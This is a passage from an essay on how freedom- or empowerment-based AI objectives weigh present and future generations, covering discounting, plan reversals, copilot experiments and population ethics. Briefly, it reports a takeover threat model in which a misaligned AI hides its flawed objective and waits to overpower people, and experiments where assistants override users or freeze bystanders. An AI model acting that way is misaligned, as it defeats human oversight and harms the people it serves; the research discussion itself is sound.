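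Heitzig and Potham propose something similar for failures of the AI itself. They would add to the world model a chance, greater than 1 − γᵣ at each step, that the AI stops working. With γᵣ at 0.99 a year, the AI's expected lifetime in the model would be less than 100 years, so it would have a reason not to make people depend on it.

Discounting for survival also gives a world without people a score of zero. That is reasonable when freedom has a positive score, but under the rule that gives each resident minus one divided by their number of options, zero is better than any living person's possible score. Heitzig and Potham's objective has the same feature, because each further year adds to the total disempowerment, so a history that stops early scores higher. To avoid favoring an empty world, a designer would have to explicitly give it a bad score.

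### Plans that reverse themselves

An AI is time-consistent if it still prefers its earlier plan when the time comes to carry it out, provided nothing unexpected has happened. This matters in the basin, where one generation might give up water on the promise that a later one will have it.

Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent with a rolling window can postpone a reward forever. In their example, the agent can collect a reward once, at any step, and the reward grows with each step it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. With a two-step window, the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and waits. One step later it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again, and the same thing happens at every later step. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the agent plans from the start to take 3/4 at the third step, and does so.

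The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if weights depend only on how far away a result is, a plan stays consistent over time only when the weights fall by a constant factor each year. The relative weight of two dates must not change as they come closer. Results 10 and 11 years away will be zero and one year away after ten years, so the ratio between their weights must be the same in both cases. This applies to every pair of neighbouring years, so each year must reduce the weight by the same factor.

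Lattimore and Hutter extended this to weights that also depend on the calendar date. Any schedule is time-consistent if the designer fixes a weight for each date at the start and the AI never changes the ratios between those weights. A deadline is therefore time-consistent, but a rolling window is not, because it gives weight to new dates as time passes.

The hyperbola from the survival argument can also lead the AI to reverse its plans if it restarts the curve every year. Suppose a reserve of water can provide ten extra livelihoods in year 100 or fourteen in year 150, and a livelihood t years away has a weight of 1/(1 + 0.01t). At the start, the ten are worth 5 and the fourteen are worth 5.6, so the AI plans to wait. In year 100 it restarts the curve, values the ten at 10 and the fourteen at 9.3, and uses the water immediately.

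But restarting the curve ignores the evidence of survival. If people have survived for 100 years, the risk is probably lower than the AI first estimated. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the rule for updating the estimate, which in this example lowers the expected risk from 1% to 0.5% a year. The fourteen livelihoods are then worth 11.2 in year 100, and the AI keeps to its plan. Uncertainty about survival can therefore justify a falling discount rate without causing reversals, as long as the AI learns from the years that have passed.

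Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, produced plan reversals in a simulation. At each of 200 steps, an agent could take a reward of 4 or continue along a six-step route to a reward of 1,000. With constant discount factors from 0.1 to 1, it never departed from its plan. With hyperbolic discounting, it departed from its plan at only one of eleven settings, but at that setting it did so at all 200 steps. Each time, it planned to take the small reward once more and then start on the route. It finished with a total reward of 792, while a patient agent earned 33,000. Reversals may occur only when two plans are nearly equal in value, but an AI that faces the same close choice every day could keep repeating the mistake.

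An agent that knows it will change its mind can treat its later selves as other players in a game and look for a plan that none of them would abandon. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a plan exists under fairly general conditions, but there may be more than one. In the example with the growing reward, one such plan yields 1/2 and another yields 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to choose time-consistent weights from the start.

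They also prove that small departures from consistency do little harm, which matters because a real AI has to stop calculating at some point. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, a cut-off after 1,000 years leaves out about 0.004% of the total weight. With a factor of 0.999, it leaves out 37%, so a far-sighted AI needs either a much longer calculation or a good estimate of the value beyond the cut-off.

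Time consistency is a good reason to prefer a constant discount factor to a rolling window, but it does not determine which factor to use, since 0.9, 0.999 and 1 are all consistent. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) points out that economists adopted constant discounting because it was easy to work with. Paul Samuelson, who introduced it in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

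### A very short deadline or none

Glisic advises giving an AI either an extremely short deadline, such as five minutes, or no deadline. He is worried about a superintelligent AI with the wrong objective, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If only the next five minutes count, starting a nuclear war gains it nothing. If there is no deadline, it can wait centuries until it is nearly certain of overpowering people. A deadline in 200 years is more dangerous, because it leaves enough time for the AI to benefit from a takeover but gives it a reason to hurry.

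This argument depends on the AI having no rivals. Glisic accepts that AIs with competing objectives would push one another to act early. Even without rivals, the delay protects people only if they use it to discover that the objective is wrong, and he expects the AI to hide the error.

The five-minute deadline has a different problem for a freedom objective, because an AI that counts only the next five minutes has no reason to leave water in the ground and would choose Pump. Operators who renewed the task every five minutes would in effect create a rolling window, and the AI would choose Pump each time. Having no deadline suits the basin better if the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the world model includes the risks to survival. But the AI would then always have a later generation to save for, which could become a reason never to let anyone use the water.

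## Would a far-sighted AI ever let people use their options?

Using an option usually closes others. A resident of the basin who trains as a doctor gives up most other careers, and irrigating the fields this summer leaves less groundwater for next summer. A freedom objective scores only the options people have, so the score often drops when someone uses one. A person choosing between four livelihoods has 2 bits of power, but after settling on one for good they have none. An AI that adds up such scores over a long future might therefore oppose every commitment and leave people with many options they never get to use.

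### A copilot that would not land

The main experimental evidence comes from Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find this very hard. Du and colleagues trained an AI copilot to share the controls, rewarding it for landing at the right site and adding a bonus for the player's empowerment. The copilot received data on the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 commands, but not on the flags. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow for a live game, so the copilot simulated ten random flights from the current position and measured the spread of their end points.

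Twenty people played 50 games with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus, not knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it. The copilot with the bonus steadied and slowed the craft, which made it easier to steer. But the bonus had to be small, because when it was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. Du and colleagues describe this failure but give no figures for it.

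A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues explained why this might happen. The closer the craft is to the landing site, the more simulated flights end in the same place, so landing lowers the bonus.

Some of the copilot's caution may have had causes other than its empowerment bonus. Du's team built on the method of sharing control in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). That paper's copilot had no empowerment bonus, only a reward for landing and penalties for crashing, speed and tilt. Twelve players landed more often and crashed less with its help, but still found it too aggressive in stabilising the craft. Four people also flew a real drone with a similar copilot, also without the bonus, so the evidence for hovering comes from the game alone.

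To preserve the player's control, both copilots overrode a command only if its expected reward fell too far below that of the best action. This did not prevent the hovering, probably because the copilot judged commands by its own reward. With a large enough bonus, a command to descend would score far below the best action.

Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* replies that hovering maximises only short-sighted empowerment. If the craft had limited fuel and the pilot could live for years after landing, a far-sighted copilot would land. This is a good reply for a lander, because waiting uses up fuel and landing makes a longer life possible. But many resources keep their value or grow if left unused.

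### Waiting for a better year

Suppose the basin's residents own a young forest that they can cut down only once. The number of things they could build from its timber grows by 3% a year. If the AI adds up the options open in each year, cutting down the forest stops the total from growing, so the AI will always oppose it. A more permissive objective would count people's options only once, in the year they cut down the forest, and would include all the options they have then.

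The AI may still never let people use their options. Waiting a year multiplies the number of options by 1.03 and their weight by the discount factor. If the discount factor is 0.98, waiting multiplies the score by 0.98 × 1.03 = 1.0094. Waiting another year therefore raises the score by about 0.9%, however long people have already waited.

Measuring the options in bits changes the result. A year's growth adds log₂ 1.03, or about 0.043 bits, whatever the size of the forest, while discounting takes 2% of the whole score. If the forest offers b bits now, waiting is better as long as

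0.98 × (b + 0.043) > b

This stops being true at about 2.1 bits, or slightly more than four options. The choice of measure can therefore matter as much as the discount factor. The table shows what the AI would do with a forest that starts with one option.

| Discount factor per year | Counting options | Measuring in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Fell at once | Fell after 24 years, at 1.0 bits |
| 0.98 | Never fell | Fell after 49 years, at 2.1 bits |
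| 0.99 | Never fell | Fell after 99 years, at 4.2 bits |
| 0.999 | Never fell | Fell after 999 years, at 42.6 bits |
| 1 | Never fell | Never fell |

Measuring options in bits rather than counting them can make an AI use them later. With a discount factor of 0.96, the AI fells the forest immediately if it counts options but waits 24 years if it measures them in bits. With bits, the wait is always one year less than the AI's effective horizon, and faster growth does not shorten it. A more far-sighted AI therefore waits longer, and one that does not discount the future waits forever.

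Economists met the same problem in growth theory, which asks how much a society should save. If savings always earn a return and all years count equally, a planner can improve on any plan to consume everything in a given year by waiting one more year. But never consuming is the worst plan, so there is no best plan. Frank Ramsey, who founded the theory in 1928 and rejected discounting, avoided the problem by assuming a highest possible level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. A freedom score with a ceiling could play the same role, but neither the number of options nor its logarithm has a ceiling.

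The problem is less severe if people can use a resource in portions. Suppose they can fell part of the forest each year, and the AI scores the options this gives them in bits. A standard result in economics is that the best plan is to fell the same fraction of the remaining forest every year, equal to one minus the discount factor, which is 2% for a factor of 0.98 and 0.1% for a factor of 0.999. Every generation then gets some timber, but a more far-sighted AI lets each one fell a smaller share of what remains, and an AI that does not discount lets them fell nothing.

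Timber that an owner never uses is worthless to her after her death, so an AI that served only her and valued her use of it would let her fell the forest in her lifetime. When the forest passes from generation to generation, there is no such deadline, because the AI can always save it for a later owner.

### Learned values for the short term

Cannell accepts that an AI maximising empowerment would favour saving over spending, and suggests dividing the work. The AI would learn what people value and use this for the near future, where such estimates are most accurate. For the distant future it would use empowerment, because almost any goal that far away calls for more power. (Cannell also considers matching the AI's discount rate to people's own.)

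This seems reasonable for one person. Someone who saves at 30 may want to spend at 60, and by then the spending is in the near future, where the AI follows learned values. The designers still have to decide where the near future ends. If they put the boundary too close, the AI's planning becomes short-sighted, and if they put it too far out, the AI may never let the person spend anything.

The AI also needs an exchange rate between enjoyment now and power later. It could learn one from how a person trades off their own present and future, but trade-offs between generations are different because the living choose how much to leave behind and those who receive it have no say. If the designers set the rate themselves and do not discount later power, the distant future could outweigh the wishes of every generation in turn. The AI might save water for the people of year 300, then weigh their wishes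 against the needs of people in year 600.

Cannell also argues that much of what looks like spending converts one kind of power into another. For example, money spent on an evening with friends can strengthen friendships that help later. This argument works better across generations. The residents could use some of the groundwater to pay for a school or a hospital, which might give people in year 300 more choices than the water would have. A far-sighted AI would have reason to support that. It would have no such reason to support a feast, so people who were free to invest their resources might not be free to use them for pleasure. Cannell agrees that some pleasures, such as an expensive meal eaten alone, are a real loss of later power.

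### Guessing what people want

An AI could also combine keeping options open with guessing people's goals. Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid and an assistant could move them. An assistant that guessed the goal from a list of two succeeded in all 100 trials, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When the real goal was missing from the list, success fell to 55%. In the failed trials, the assistant put a block on the goal and the person waited next to it, which gave the assistant no new evidence. An assistant that kept options open by maximising empowerment always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps.

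Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment would have solved the failed cases, because the assistant would have moved the block away. As the same reviewer noticed, their lander copilot already combined the two approaches. It earned a reward for landing and could infer where the player was heading from recent commands. The higher landing rate is therefore evidence for the combination, and the hovering shows what happens when empowerment dominates.

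Heitzig and Potham suggest a more gradual combination. Their AI would start by giving every possible goal equal weight, then shift the weights as it learned what a person wanted. Suppose the only goals are A and B, and the AI thinks A is the right one with probability p. In their measure with ζ = 2, doing A immediately scores p, because A is attained and B is lost. Keeping both open for one more step scores γₕ², because the person can still attain either goal, but one step later. An AI that considers only the person's present power would do A once p is above γₕ². With γₕ at 0.99, it would have to be 98% sure. The coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues follows a similar principle when it writes only the predictable parts of a program.

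Both methods depend on evidence about the person. People in year 300 have not done anything yet, so the AI would keep giving all their possible goals equal weight. It would then score outcomes for the living partly by whether they get what they want, and outcomes for the unborn only by how many options they have. The AI could become confident that today's farmers want the water, but never equally confident about what later people would want it for. Which group gains depends on how the AI combines the two kinds of score.

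### Asking again before obeying

Heitzig and Potham argue that their AI would let people act even if it knew nothing about what those people wanted. If the AI never lets anyone fell the forest, the capability score C is zero for every goal that needs the timber. An option that people can never use adds nothing to their power, so the AI gains nothing by withholding it forever. This is a strong answer to the original objection, and Du and colleagues' measure of empowerment has no equivalent.

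They prove a result of this kind in their example of asking for confirmation, where the person has two possible goals and errs 10% of the time. Each question takes one step, and if the answers do not all match, the process starts again. With γₕ at 0.99, their formula gives the following values of C:

| Confirmations before obeying | C for either goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.96 (slightly lower) |
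| 9 | 0.77 |
| 49 | 0.01 |

The AI asks one question, which catches most mistakes, and then obeys, because further questions would lose more through delay and failed rounds than they would save.

However, the proof assumes that γᵣ is 0, so the AI gains nothing from preserving a choice for later. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham wrote that the number of questions rises as the person and the AI become more patient, and that delaying an irreversible action lets the person keep decision power for longer.

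An AI that values people's power might carry out their decisions only after a very long delay. Suppose a resident must decide once and for all whether a piece of land becomes a lake or a town, and the AI can commit to carrying out the decision after a set number of years. The resident has up to 1 bit of power while the decision is open, less if the wait is long, and 0 bits afterwards. An AI that does not discount therefore gains from each extra year of delay as long as the resident's power during that year is above zero. In Heitzig and Potham's measure with ζ = 2, this gives a delay of 34 years if γₕ is 0.99 and 346 years if it is 0.999. With both discount factors at 0.99 and the aversion settings at 1, the delay is still about 30 years.

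The resident would die before a 346-year delay ended. The measure partly guards against such delays because it scores each person separately. Someone who will die before the AI obeys has a C of zero for seeing the goal attained in their lifetime. An AI that kept every generation waiting would therefore get a low score for all of them.

But this does not settle which generation may use something that can only be used once. The AI could save the forest for a later generation, which would have more options for the timber, and leave every earlier generation with nothing. Whether it does so depends on how it weighs one generation's loss against another's gain. Asking for confirmation also works differently over such periods, because the next generation may be the one to answer. If their answer is different, it may reflect a real disagreement, but the model would treat it as a mistake and start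 again.

Heitzig and Potham also expect that an AI that cares about later power would give people the means to harm themselves only if it thought they would most probably not do so. In the basin, the AI might let a generation have powerful pumps only as long as it expected that generation not to use them.

### Keeping power at today's level

The same paper describes a way to use the measure as a limit instead of something to maximise. The AI would learn what people want and help them get it, but could take an action only if the expected long-term score was at least as high as it would be if power stayed at the current generation's level forever. This deals with postponement because people may use anything above that level. For example, they could fell each year's growth of the forest and keep the rest standing. The limit also works when savers and users belong to different generations, since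 no generation has to leave its successors better off than itself.

The limit still depends on the discount factor, γᵣ. Suppose each resident of the basin has four livelihoods before either plan begins, and staying at that level scores the same as Hold. Under the rule of minus one divided by the number of options, the limit rules out Pump if today and year 300 count equally. If γᵣ is 0.99 a year, Pump scores higher than Hold, so the limit allows the AI to drain the groundwater.

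Heitzig and Potham also warn that such limits may be impossible to meet. If people will lose options as the climate dries, whatever the AI does, the limit could forbid every action, including those that would slow the loss.

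## Whose freedom counts if most people are not yet born?

Both a freedom objective and a limit that keeps power at today's level measure the power of some group of people. The group could be the user, everyone alive, everyone who will exist whatever the AI does, or everyone who might exist. People outside the group are at risk because the AI isn't penalized for reducing their freedom and may do so whenever that helps someone in the group.

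### One user and one bystander

Whom the AI serves matters even with only two people. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated five-by-five grids, each with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal and get a new one when they reach it.

The researchers trained the assistant to help only the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment over the next three steps or by helping the user reach the current goal. They then measured the bystander's empowerment and compared it with what the bystander had alongside an assistant that acted at random. They did this in 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and its revised version gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

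| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's objective made little difference when the assistant could only move adjacent boxes, but a large difference when it could do more. An assistant that pursued the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when the two people were close together. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistant that estimated the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because its estimate already assumed that the bystander would move randomly.

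The assistant could also do harm without interfering. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. An assistant that moves boxes at random would probably free the bystander eventually, so some of the losses in the table may come from the assistant failing to help. The difference between failing to help and interfering hardly matters for people born in 300 years, since they can lose their freedom as easily through either.

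As a remedy, Yang and colleagues tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in 110 other layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. The researchers gave both people equal weight and say there is no ground truth about whom to put first. They add that the method requires knowing what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic when there are many of them. It would be even harder to know what people who do not exist yet will be able to do.

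### Only people alive today

Counting everyone alive would protect the bystander but not the bystander's unborn grandchildren. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) shows how much can depend on whom we count in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when people should launch an AI far more capable than they are if only the interests of people who already exist matter. He counts years of life rather than freedom, but the problem of choosing whom to include is the same.

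Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching now gives people more years on average than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. Giving less weight to later years makes the gamble less attractive. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the limit falls to about 44%, or 72% if life after the launch is twice as good. When waiting makes the AI safer, the best choice in Bostrom's models is often to delay, but usually by no more than a few years.

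The result also depends on how the interests of living people are weighed against one another. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. A later launch is favoured if years beyond about 70 add little to a life, since the young then have the most to lose. He rejects that view, arguing that people value late years less only because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch could remove.

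Counting later generations changes the result far more than any of these adjustments. Schmidt cites an estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, or about 12,000 for each person now alive. If they would each live for 70 years unless the launch kills everyone, and superintelligence would not change their lives, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 0.16%. It would be higher if superintelligence improved later lives or prevented other disasters, but people could also launch it later, which would make a risky launch now harder to justify. Bostrom leaves future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note to an online version, he adds that the analysis for future generations "might never get done".

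The membership of "everyone alive" also changes over time. If the designers fix the list of people on the day they switch the AI on, everyone on it will be dead in about 120 years, and the AI will have nobody left to serve. If the AI keeps updating the list, it gives children no weight until they are born and full weight afterwards. As with a rolling window, the AI could then drain a well this year and next year rate that decision as a mistake, because it now counts the children born since.

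### Everyone who will exist whatever the AI does

If an AI's objective counts only the future people who would exist whatever the AI chooses, it leaves out almost everyone born after the first few generations. A designer might want this restriction because it avoids having to decide whether creating people is good.

Who is born depends on which egg meets which sperm, so even a small change in the timing of conception produces a different child. People in the river basin would take different jobs, live in different places and meet different partners under Pump than under Hold. These differences spread with each generation, and by year 300 probably nobody living in the valley under one plan would have been born under the other.

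The philosopher Derek Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. Under Pump, a woman living in the basin in year 300 has two livelihoods to choose from. She would not have had four livelihoods to choose from under Hold, because she would never have existed. If her life is worth living, Pump has not made her worse off, and the same is true of all her neighbours. An AI that considered only harm to particular individuals would find that salting the valley had harmed none of them, and would choose Pump.

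Most people would still think something has gone wrong. One answer is to compare positions instead of individuals. Schmidt allows that we may have duties to types of future people, such as whoever lives in the basin in year 300. He also mentions views that match people across outcomes by rank, comparing the least free person under Pump with the least free person under Hold. Heitzig and Potham's Anonymity axiom has the same effect, because it makes the score depend on how many people have each level of power, not on who they are. With 1,000 residents under either plan, an AI that follows this axiom counts Pump as a loss of freedom even though no individual has lost anything.

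This solves the problem only if both plans lead to the same number of people. If there are 1,000 residents under Pump and 600 under Hold, 400 of the Pump residents have no counterpart under Hold, and the AI needs a view on whether it is good that they exist.

### Making people free or making free people

Schmidt asks whether we have a duty only to "make people free" or also to "make free people". The first means giving more options to whoever exists. The second would make it good to create a person because that person would have many options.

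His own answer depends on why freedom matters. If freedom is a good to promote, he assumes that there is a reason to create people who will have a lot of it. If freedom matters because we must respect persons, he assumes what philosophers call the Asymmetry, the view that there is a reason not to create people who would have very little freedom, but no reason to create people who would have a lot. Human extinction is an enormous loss on the first assumption, because it removes all later freedom, but on the second it is objectionable mainly if people lose their freedom in the process.

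The Asymmetry is dangerous as a scoring rule, even though it sounds reasonable. Suppose a very unfree life scores −1 and a free life scores 0, because creating it is neither good nor bad. If every child has a 1% chance of growing up very unfree, every birth has an expected score of −0.01, and free lives can't offset it. An AI that followed only the Asymmetry would therefore score highest if nobody had children. Schmidt avoids this result because he also counts freedom as a good to be promoted. He notes that philosophers have struggled to make the Asymmetry work, and cites surveys in which most people outside philosophy rejected the intuitions behind it.

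Schmidt also describes a compromise that gives some weight to several views. Under this compromise, a new life makes the world better if it is above a certain range, worse if it is below the range, and leaves the world equally good if it is within it. This would suit measures of freedom, because most of them have no negative values, so the birth of someone who could choose almost nothing would count as an improvement under a simple total.

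Taken literally, however, the compromise leads to a contradiction. Suppose the range runs from 1.5 to 2.5 bits. Adding a person with 1.6 bits leaves the world as good as it was, and so does adding the same person with 2.4 bits. The two resulting worlds must then be equally good, yet the person is freer in the second. The usual repair is to treat worlds with and without a person in the range as impossible to rank. That removes the contradiction, but the AI still has to act, so it would need some other rule for deciding.

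### Total, average or median

One simple objective is the total of people's freedom scores. In *Freedom Is All We Need*, Glisic likes that every life adds something to this total. But a million people who each score 0.01 have a higher total than 10,000 people who each score 0.9. Philosophers call the equivalent result for wellbeing the Repugnant Conclusion.

Glisic proposes adjusting the total for population size, so that a population 50% larger needs a total 50% higher to count as equal. In effect, this turns the total into an average. He points out that the AI would then encourage a birth only if it expected the child to score above the average. He also considers using the mean or the median, but notes that an AI might have no reason to cure someone with a low score, since that person's death would raise both. The table shows this for five people who score 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, where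 the person scoring 0.3 has a curable disease.

| What happens | Total | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3.1 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| The AI cures the patient, who rises to 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| The patient dies | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A child is born who scores 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The patient's death ranks above the cure on both mean and median freedom of action. Glisic would forbid the AI to harm anyone, but that rule would not require it to treat the sick. He still thinks a mean or median could turn out to be the best choice with the right adjustments.

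An AI that averaged the number of livelihoods open to everyone who ever lives would rate Pump highest if nobody lived in the basin afterwards. Under Pump, residents have eight livelihoods today and two in year 300, an average of five if the population is the same at both dates. If nobody lived there in year 300, the average would be eight.

Glisic also proposes giving older people's scores more weight, up to an age at which the weight stops rising, so that the objective includes some of their experience without letting them dominate. He expects this to reduce the AI's incentive to influence births, because a newborn's score would take years to matter.

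How the designers calculate the average also matters. Suppose ten adults and one child all score 0.8, and the child has a quarter of an adult's weight. Dividing the weighted total by the number of people gives 0.75, so the child's birth appears to have made things worse. Dividing by the sum of the weights leaves the average at 0.8. The designers would also have to specify the date at which the AI measures people's ages. Someone who is 40 in year 300 has full weight if the AI uses ages at that date, but none if it uses ages today, because that person has not been born yet.

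### A formula that protects the weakest

Heitzig and Potham combine the individual power of everyone at one moment into a single figure, P:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + 2^(−ξI₃) + …)

I₁, I₂ and so on are the power of each person, in bits. Each term in the brackets measures how powerless that person is. If ξ (xi) is 1, someone with 0 bits adds 1 to the sum, someone with 1 bit adds ½, and someone with 3 bits adds ⅛. The logarithm converts the sum back into bits, and the minus sign makes higher results better.

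A larger ξ gives more protection to people with little power. If eight people have 1 bit each and ξ is 3, each person adds ⅛ to the sum, so the sum is 1 and P is 0. If one of them falls to 0 bits, that person's term alone is 1. The other seven can shrink their terms by gaining power, but never to zero, so the sum stays above 1 and P stays below 0. No gain to the seven can make up for one person's loss of their last choice between two things. Heitzig and Potham accept that this may look extreme, but defend it with the idea that every individual has some minimal rights.

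The protection depends on how many other people there are. If eight others start with 1 bit each and all rise above 2 bits, their gains outweigh the one person's loss. To rule this out for 8 billion others who start with 1 bit each, ξ would have to be about 33. A value of ξ that protects people in a village might therefore fail to protect them in a world population.

The formula behaves oddly when the number of people can change. Heitzig and Potham do not consider this case, because their model has a fixed set of people and they leave population ethics unresolved. The results still follow from putting different numbers into P. In the table, ξ is 1 and everyone alive has 3 bits. The middle column includes only the living. The last column includes eight possible people from the start, with 0 bits for those not yet born.

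| People alive | P if only the living are listed | P if all eight possible people are listed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 2 | −2.6 |
| 0 | No upper bound | −3 |

If only living people are counted, each extra person lowers P, however free they are. If nobody is alive, the sum in the brackets is zero and P has no upper bound, so an AI that maximised P would prefer an empty world to any other. This follows from one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, which requires that adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged, so adding anyone with less than unlimited power lowers it. This problem does not arise for a fixed set of people, because they all appear in every comparison.

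If the list includes everyone who might be born, the AI has reason to bring as many of them as possible into existence. So who is on the list determines whether the AI favours or opposes births, and it also affects how the AI values deaths. Suppose four people have 3 bits each and one dies. P rises from 1 to 1.4 if the AI takes that person off the list, but falls to −0.5 if it keeps them on at 0 bits. Keeping the dead on the list would stop the AI from gaining by their deaths. But if the unborn stayed off the list, every birth would add someone who will eventually die and remain on it at 0 bits, so the AI would have even more reason to prevent births.

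Dividing the sum in the brackets by the number of people would remove the effect of population size, so any number of people with 3 bits each would score 3. But the result is a kind of average, so the AI would again gain if the least free person disappeared.

A more cautious approach would be to score every plan with the same population forecast, so that the AI gains nothing by encouraging or preventing births. This fits Schmidt's finding that making later people freer, whoever they turn out to be, is important under total, average and rank-based views. These views differ much more on how many people there should be, which the AI could leave to the people who decide whether to have children. But a fixed forecast would not help with plans that could lead to extinction, because it would ignore their effect on how many people exist.

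### Who counts as human?

All these rules assume that the AI can tell who is a person. Schmidt has argued elsewhere that animals' freedom matters, but he leaves animals out of his discussion of future people to keep it manageable. Glisic asks how an objective should represent other conscious beings, and whether human values would protect them enough.

Digital minds could make the question urgent because they could make up most of the future population. These would be conscious or otherwise morally important minds that run on computers, perhaps including copies of human brains. Schmidt cites estimates that rise from 10¹⁴ future people to between 10¹⁸ and 10⁴⁵ in scenarios with artificial persons or settlements in space. Bostrom sets digital minds aside, along with several other topics that he considers important but too unusual for his paper.

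Unlike people, digital minds might be easy to copy. Suppose someone makes a million copies of a mind with 3 bits of power. A plain total rises by 3 million bits, so an AI that maximises it would try to fill every computer with copies. An average rises if the copied mind is freer than average. With ξ at 1 and only existing minds on the list, P falls from 3 for a single mind to about −17 for a million, so an AI that maximises P would try to prevent copying.

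The AI might also count itself among those whose freedom matters. A plain total would then reward it for taking power, which a freedom objective should discourage. P weakens this incentive because the gain from making a mind more powerful approaches zero as its power grows. Excluding the AI by name would be safer, but the exclusion becomes hard to apply if the AI can create other minds or merge with human ones.

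Digital minds that have interests of their own will be in the same position as the bystander in Disempower-Grid if designers exclude them. But if designers include them and give every copy full weight, whoever owns the most computers can decide whose freedom counts most.

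## How should the freedom of different generations be weighed?

Besides specifying whom to count, an AI's objective needs a rule for comparing one generation's gains with another's losses. Suppose three generations of equal size live in the river basin one after another, and the AI can bring about any of three histories. In history A, every generation has 4 bits of power, measured by P. In B, the first generation gives up much of its water to build reservoirs and schools, and the three generations have 2, 5 and 8 bits. In C, the first generation drains the wells, and the three generations have 6, 4 and 1 bits.

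| Rule | A (4, 4, 4) | B (2, 5, 8) | C (6, 4, 1) | Best history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the bits | 12 | 15 | 11 | B |
| Add them up, halving the weight with each generation | 7 | 6.5 | 8.25 | C |
| Look only at the worst-off generation | 4 | 2 | 1 | A |

### Does lateness make freedom matter less?

Halving the weight with each generation is a steep form of pure time preference. Ramsey called such discounting "ethically indefensible" in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) and blamed it on a weak imagination. Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen illustrated the objection in 1992 with someone who learns at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted more dessert. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would outweigh about 500 million deaths 2,000 years later.

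The argument behind such examples is that when a person lives is irrelevant to how much they matter. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, cites the philosopher Simon Caney, who points out that being born later does not make people less deserving or their needs less pressing. Caney and John Rawls both reject utilitarianism, so the argument does not depend on adding up everyone's happiness. It applies equally to freedom, since being able to farm is as useful to a farmer in year 300 as to one today.

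Economists disagree more. In a dispute over climate policy, William Nordhaus used a rate of pure time preference of 1.5% a year, while Nicholas Stern used 0.1%, which he included only to allow for the risk of extinction. If a generation lasts 30 years, B has the highest discounted sum at rates below about 1.2%, such as Stern's, and C has the highest at rates above that, such as Nordhaus's. A never has the highest sum, because a discounted sum does not account for how evenly freedom is shared.

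### Ties to nearer generations

Mogensen defends a different reason for giving nearer generations more weight. A man can care more about his wife than about strangers without thinking that strangers matter less. Similarly, people may care most about their children, somewhat less about their grandchildren, and so on. Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship". Kinship here means any family relationship, biological or not, that gives people reason to favour one another.

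Parfit objected that such ties cannot excuse inflicting grave harm. Mogensen replies that they do affect the ethics of harm. It may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the reasons against doing so are much stronger if the one is your own child. He adds that the non-identity problem makes it hard to say that decisions with effects over centuries harm anyone in particular.

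A more serious limit is that people have such ties only to their own families. A resident of the basin with no relatives downstream has no family reason to favour people living there in year 50 over those living there in year 300. Mogensen suggests that this limit largely disappears when humanity as a whole makes the decision, as with climate change, because present humanity has ties to everyone in the next generation.

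However, the combined ties between a later person and everyone alive today might not fade. Suppose each generation halves the strength of a tie. A child has two parents, a grandchild has four grandparents and a great-grandchild has eight great-grandparents, so the total stays the same. Discounting then requires the further claim that a few close ties matter more than many distant ones.

An AI has no relatives of its own. It could give later generations less weight because they are more distantly related to the people who switched it on, but 50 years later it would be serving people whose closest ties are to other generations. If the AI is meant to serve every generation, the first generation's family ties are a poor reason to favour that generation.

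### How much sacrifice do equal weights demand?

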